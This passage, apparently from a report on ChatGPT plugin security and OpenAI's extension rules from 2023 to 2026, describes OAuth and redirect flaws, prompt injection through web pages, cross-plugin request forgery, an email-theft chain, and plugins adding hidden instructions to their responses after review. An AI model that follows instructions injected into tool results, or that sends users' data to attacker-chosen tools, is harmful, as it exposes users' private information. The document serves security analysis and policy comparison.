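- 24 stated that they required authentication but answered without it.
- 8 answered when the researchers included a token, a string that works like a password, which they had found in the manifest.

One sentence in the paper describes the 141 as requiring additional authentication, but both tables that break down the results list them as not requiring it.

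Having no login was sensible for many plugins. A weather service, for example, reveals nothing private by giving a stranger the forecast, though Yan and colleagues warn that outsiders could overload its server or build their own product on it for free. For the 141 plugins without a login, there was no rule to break. The other 32 are more worrying because their developers required a login, but requests without one still got through. OpenAI could have found this during review by sending one such request, unless the fault appeared after approval.

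A few developers accounted for many of the cases. Of the 173 plugins, 18 had contact addresses at mixerbox.com and 10 had addresses at copilot.us. Another nine had Gmail addresses, although OpenAI's early documentation had required the contact email to belong to the plugin's own domain. Either OpenAI had relaxed that requirement or it was not applying it.

#### Listings and legal pages

The researchers also compared what users saw in the store with the manifests they had found. They compared names and descriptions by text similarity and required links to match exactly. They found differences in 69 plugins: the name in 34, the description in 8 and the link to the legal document in 27. Some developers had probably failed to update one copy. Others may have been trying to climb the store's alphabetical list, such as by putting "AAA" before a name. OpenAI required developers to resubmit a changed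 manifest, and at least some of these differences suggest that they had not. A review before publication couldn't catch later edits, but OpenAI could have run the same comparison automatically.

Legal pages were worse. The researchers' program could not open the links for 271 of the 1,038 plugins, or 26%, though some of these sites may have worked in an ordinary browser and blocked only automated visitors. Another 118 links led to pages with no legal content, often a company's home page, and only 116 led to a privacy policy. OpenAI required developers to supply a link but, according to Yan and colleagues, neither specified nor reviewed what the page had to contain, which would explain the irrelevant pages. The dead links show that OpenAI also did not keep checking whether plugins met the link requirement. Users sending personal information to a plugin often had no way to learn what its developer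 would do with it.

#### OpenAI's reply and the second test

Yan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, with instructions for reproducing the problems, through Bugcrowd, which companies use to receive reports of security flaws. OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but said that fixing the problems was outside its scope. The researchers did not contact the plugins' developers, because there were too many, and never learned whether OpenAI had passed the reports on.

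OpenAI had a point about the repairs, since it couldn't rewrite code on another company's server. But it ran the store, so it could have warned the developers or withdrawn their plugins until they fixed the problem, as it had done with Chat with Code.

On 9 April 2024, the last day the store was available, the researchers repeated their tests:

| Problem | First test | 9 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
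| Manifest readable by anyone | 368 | 282 |
| Store listing and manifest differed | 69 | 61 |
| API answered outsiders, no plugin login required | 141 | 89 |
| API answered outsiders despite a login requirement | 24 | 17 |
| API answered outsiders who used a token from the manifest | 8 | 5 |

The number of plugins that responded to outsiders fell from 173 to 111. It is hard to know how much of the drop came from developers fixing the problem. With the store about to close, some had presumably switched off their servers, which would also have lowered the count.

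### Flaws in installation and login

Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, looked at how users connected plugins to their accounts. On 13 March 2024, Salt Security (2024) announced three kinds of flaw, one in ChatGPT and two in outside services. Its researchers had found the first in June 2023. They reported the problems to OpenAI in July and to the plugin developers in September, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*.

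The flaw in ChatGPT was in the last step of an OAuth installation, when the plugin's website sent the browser back with a code. ChatGPT then needed to confirm that the same person had started the installation. The usual method is to issue a random value at the start and check for it at the end. TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins* reports that OpenAI had used a value an attacker could guess.

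An attacker could therefore start installing their own plugin, stop before the last step and send the final link to someone else. When that person's browser opened the link, ChatGPT installed the attacker's plugin on their account without asking. The attacker could write the plugin so that ChatGPT forwarded almost anything in the chat to it, including passwords, according to the Salt report quoted in Security Affairs' *Researchers found multiple flaws in ChatGPT plugins*. SC Media says the victim had to click the link, but TechTarget reports that the attack might have worked without a click. Both could be right, because a web page can sometimes make a browser open a link without a click.

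The mistake was in OpenAI's own software, so rules for developers could not have prevented it and reviews of their plugins would not have found it. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, told TechTarget that OpenAI had since fixed it.

The second flaw was in PluginLab, a service that developers used to build plugins and handle their logins. PluginLab issued login codes for whichever member number a request contained, without checking who had sent it. It calculated that number from the member's email address with a public formula. An attacker who knew someone's email address could therefore get a code for their account and give it to ChatGPT, without the victim clicking anything. Salt's researchers demonstrated this with AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about code on GitHub, by listing a victim's private repositories and reading files in them.

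The third flaw affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. A login link contains the address where the website should send the code after login, and the website is supposed to accept only ChatGPT's address. These plugins accepted any address, so an attacker could put their own address in the link, persuade a user to click it, receive the code and enter that user's account with the plugin. OpenAI had been strict about redirects when it fetched a manifest, but it left the equivalent check on login links to each developer.

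Salt Security said that OpenAI and the outside companies had fixed all three problems quickly, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

The faults at PluginLab and Kesem AI were on servers whose code OpenAI did not see. Reviewers could have found them only by tampering with the login requests, as researchers at Salt Labs did. A plugin could meet the checklist's OAuth requirement even if its login let strangers in. Salt Labs asked OpenAI to explain the risks more clearly in its documentation, arguing that developers who knew about them could have avoided some of the flaws. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that manipulating login redirects was a "well-trod problem" and that every new technology goes through a period of such mistakes.

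## How GPTs replaced plugins and what became of the rules

Within about three months of the plugins' launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer from Human Loop that they did not have "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them in the form OpenAI offered. The interview later disappeared from the web. OpenAI had requested its removal, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*.

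Willison, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, agreed in June 2023. He used OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter every day but had not made a habit of using any outside developer's plugin. He also quoted Rickard, who thought chat was the wrong interface for plugins because people who knew what they wanted could often get it with a few clicks on a website, and those who didn't found the model hard to steer.

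OpenAI introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023 at DevDay, its first developer conference, and took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen the same day. Yan and colleagues recorded that it also stopped accepting new plugins that month. Developers in the forum thread *Are plugins no longer available?* found only one line in OpenAI's documentation: "The GPT marketplace will supersede the plugin store."

OpenAI promised in its launch post, *Introducing GPTs*, to open that marketplace, the GPT Store, later in November. The store opened on 10 January 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT Store for custom chatbots and new ChatGPT subscription* (2024). For about two months, developers could neither submit a plugin to the old store nor list anything in the new one. A developer in the forum thread who built plugins for clients wished OpenAI had kept the old store running until the new one was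 ready.

Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reported that support for plugins would continue, though Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, had hinted that they would eventually become part of GPTs. Just before Christmas, OpenAI emailed plugin developers suggesting they move their work to GPTs. Gizmodo reported that Kilpatrick told one annoyed recipient that plugins "aren't going away yet" and that he expected most people to switch once the GPT Store opened.

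### Why OpenAI closed the plugin store

OpenAI closed plugins in two steps, according to its official notice, as repeated in the post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins* on its forum. From 19 March 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them. They could continue existing conversations until 9 April.

OpenAI said in the notice that it was ending plugins because users and builders had taken up GPTs. The plugin store had a little more than 1,000 plugins, while the GPT Store had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI also said that GPTs included many improvements plugin users had asked for and had reached "full feature parity" with plugins.

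The two totals don't fairly measure demand. Anyone could make a GPT by describing it in a chat, and it might consist only of written instructions. A plugin needed a working server and OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had accepted no new plugins since November. But low demand for plugins fits what Altman had said the year before, when they had no competition from GPTs.

OpenAI did not give security as a reason. Gizmodo suggested that security concerns may have played a part, citing researchers who had told Wired that plugins could expose chat histories and personal information. The article offers no evidence of OpenAI's motives.

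### How a GPT did a plugin's work

GPTs replaced plugins with actions, which connect a GPT to an outside API that its builder defines. OpenAI told plugin developers that much of the setup was similar. For example, a company with a to-do plugin could keep its server and build a GPT that called it. ChatGPT still sent the requests, and the server's replies went into the conversation.

The main change was that the builder of a GPT, rather than its user, chose the outside services in advance. Plugin users had switched on up to three plugins, often from different companies, and let ChatGPT choose among them. GPT users instead opened a GPT to do a particular job.

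OpenAI had told plugin developers not to control ChatGPT's mood or personality. The move to GPTs removed much of the reason for this ban. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes the builder's instructions as the place to define a GPT's "behavior, tone, goals, and boundaries". Someone who opens a travel company's GPT expects that company's manner and products. In a plugin, the same instructions could have affected a conversation in which the user was also relying on plugins from two other companies.

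The switch to GPTs also made cross-plugin request forgery harder to set up, because a single conversation was less likely to involve both a stranger's web page and the user's mailbox. It did not solve prompt injection, since a builder could give one GPT both web search and an action, and text from a malicious page could then still reach a model that could call the action.

OpenAI moved some of the responsibility for getting users' approval into ChatGPT; under the plugin rules, that step had depended on each developer's code. At the launch of GPTs, OpenAI said that users would choose whether to send data to any outside API a GPT used. On its current help page, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may ask" for approval, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action. OpenAI also tells users that it does not audit or control what outside services do with their data, and that they should use only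 GPTs whose services they trust.

### The January 2024 rules for GPT builders

OpenAI published new usage policies on 10 January 2024, the day the GPT Store opened. The changelog in OpenAI's current policies describes them as clearer and more specific to each service. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, summarised them for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Besides the prohibitions that applied to everyone, people building GPTs could not:

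- ask users for sensitive identifiers
- take action on a user's behalf without authorisation
- use other people's content without permission
- misrepresent what a GPT was for
- aim a GPT at children under 13

Two of the GPT rules carried over ideas from the plugin rules. The ban on misrepresenting a GPT's purpose served the same purpose as the old requirement that a plugin's manifest match what its API did. The ban on unauthorised action addressed the same problem as the plugin rule on user confirmation, but let builders choose how to comply. OpenAI could respond to violations with warnings, limits on sharing, or exclusion from the GPT Store and from any payments to builders.

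To list a GPT in the store, a builder had to verify a name or a website. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* describes a review process with human and automated checks, and users could also report GPTs. The store received hundreds of thousands of GPTs in under ten weeks, so most of the reviewing was presumably automated.

### How the name "plugin" returned

In December 2025, OpenAI began accepting submissions for another kind of ChatGPT extension, called "apps". *ChatGPT transforms into a platform with new directory* (2025), a news report from that month, noted that OpenAI called its new listing an app directory and avoided the word "plugins".

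OpenAI brought the word "plugin" back to ChatGPT's store on 9 July 2026, when it replaced the App Directory with a Plugin Directory, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Existing app connections kept working. OpenAI was already using the name in Codex, its software development product, where it announced a plugin for the cloud company DigitalOcean on 25 June.

A 2026 plugin can contain an MCP server, skills or both. An MCP server offers tools to AI models through the Model Context Protocol, and each tool does one job, such as searching a user's notes. Skills are written instructions for carrying out a task, along with any supporting files.

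OpenAI is now retiring GPTs in favour of these plugins. It announced this to administrators of business accounts on 11 September 2026 in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), and stopped most Enterprise workspaces from creating new GPTs on 26 October. People with personal accounts can't create them either. The standard retirement date for Enterprise is 11 December 2026, but some workspaces have until 11 February 2027. The change will reach every ChatGPT plan, though OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* gives detailed dates only for Enterprise.

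OpenAI plans to convert a GPT's instructions into a skill and carry over its connected apps, but builders will have to rebuild custom actions, according to the blog of Pickaxe, a competitor. A developer who turned a 2023 plugin into a GPT would therefore have to rebuild for the second time in under three years.

### The 2023 and 2026 rules compared

The 2026 rules come from OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, from OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* and from its submission guide.

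| Subject | 2023 plugins | 2026 plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | No steering of the model's behaviour | Skills can instruct the model; descriptions cannot override OpenAI's safeguards or conceal behaviour |
| Rival plugins | No instructions to avoid them | No attempt to influence how the model selects or uses them |
| Approval of actions | Developers had to obtain user confirmation | Developers label each tool's effects for ChatGPT's safeguards, and remain responsible for confirming irreversible actions |
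| Privacy documents | A link to a legal page, with no set content | A published privacy policy with required content |
| Developer identity | Contact email and legal page on the plugin's domain | A verified person or business, and proof of control over the server's domain |
| Changes after approval | Resubmission of a changed manifest | Review of changed listings and skills; automated checks of changed tools |
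| Appeals | Developers fixed the plugin and resubmitted it | Reply to the rejection email, or appeal an automated finding |

#### Instructions, rivals and advertising

OpenAI has replaced its broad ban on steering with narrower rules. Every tool's description must now state what the tool does, when to use it, and any limits or side effects. In 2023, developers struggled to tell whether that kind of guidance counted as steering.

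The rules now limit how a plugin can affect the rest of the conversation. Its description cannot praise it at a rival's expense or recommend "overly broad triggering" beyond what the user has asked for. Expedia's 2023 instruction about travel queries would break these rules. Tools cannot have names such as "best" or "pick_me". A plugin also cannot tell the model to call another plugin to finish its work, although in 2023 OpenAI gave priority to plugins that worked well together.

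OpenAI has also settled the advertising dispute with a rule that plugins "must not serve advertisements". It has added a limit on what they can sell, which is currently only physical goods.

In 2023, the plugin guidelines required developers to label ChatGPT-written emails and messages as AI-generated. The guidelines no longer include this requirement, although OpenAI's general usage policies prohibit deception, spam and impersonation.

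#### Approval and the design of tools

The 2023 launch rule required confirmation depending on the type of web request. Under the 2026 labels, developers must instead describe what a tool does: whether it only reads, whether it could do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it can reach the open internet. For example, the developer of a tool that sends email has to mark it as not read-only, because it changes something outside the chat, and as capable of irreversible actions, because a sent message can't be taken back.

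These labels would also have distinguished the two plugins in Rehberger's email theft. Reading a mailbox and loading a web page are both read-only, but a tool that can load any address must carry the open-internet label. ChatGPT could use that label to stop private data from leaving. However, the guidelines do not specify which labels make ChatGPT ask for approval, so it is unclear whether the same attack would now trigger an approval request. OpenAI does say that with the Apple Messages plugin, ChatGPT by default asks the user to approve both the message and its recipients.

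OpenAI now also requires a separate tool for each operation and bans any "generic executor" that reaches operations OpenAI has not been able to review individually. This new rule would have caught Chat with Code, which gave ChatGPT wide access to GitHub through a single general request. With separate tools, a reviewer can see that a plugin can make a private repository public, and check how its developer has labelled that tool.

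#### What reviewers receive

Developers used to submit two or three sample questions. OpenAI now asks developers with an MCP server for five cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should not act, and a video showing it in use. If the service needs a login, the developer must supply a test account that works immediately. Judging by Cosmin's 2023 logs, nobody had tried his plugin before OpenAI refused it. The new requirements would have given reviewers a fuller account of what it did, but OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a developer still can't be sure that a person will run every case.

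OpenAI's review now includes privacy policies. A policy must cover what personal data the plugin collects, why, who receives it, how long the developer keeps it, and what control users have over it. OpenAI lists undisclosed user data in a tool's responses as a common reason for rejection. Plugins also may not collect payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers or passwords, even if their privacy policies mention them.

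To prove control of a domain, the developer places a code from OpenAI in the site's /.well-known folder, which held the plugin manifest in 2023. OpenAI separately verifies the identity of the person or business named in the listing, which the domain check cannot confirm.

#### Changes after approval

OpenAI now scans each published MCP server daily. It withholds new tools until they pass automated checks. When an existing tool changes, OpenAI keeps using its old description until the new one passes. Suppose a developer adds a tool for creating notes and changes an existing tool for searching them. If only the new tool passes, users get it, and the search tool keeps its old description.

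A developer requested something similar in 2023, and the objection then was that OpenAI did not have the old server code. It still doesn't, so it tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the old description while they wait.

The scans cover the tools' descriptions and other published details, but not their code, which stays with the developer. OpenAI lets developers change server code and live results without a new review, as long as the tool still fits its published description. As in 2023, a plugin could therefore pass review and later add instructions to its responses. That would break the rules, but a scan that compares tool descriptions would not detect it.

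#### Refusals and removals

When an MCP server or its tools fail review, OpenAI now tells the developer which checks they failed. The developer can correct the plugin, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. Developers can also appeal an automated finding about a changed tool, though automatic updates to the server's tools pause until the appeal ends. These steps would have helped the developers who received refusals without reasons in 2023. OpenAI still reserves the right to reject or remove any plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice".
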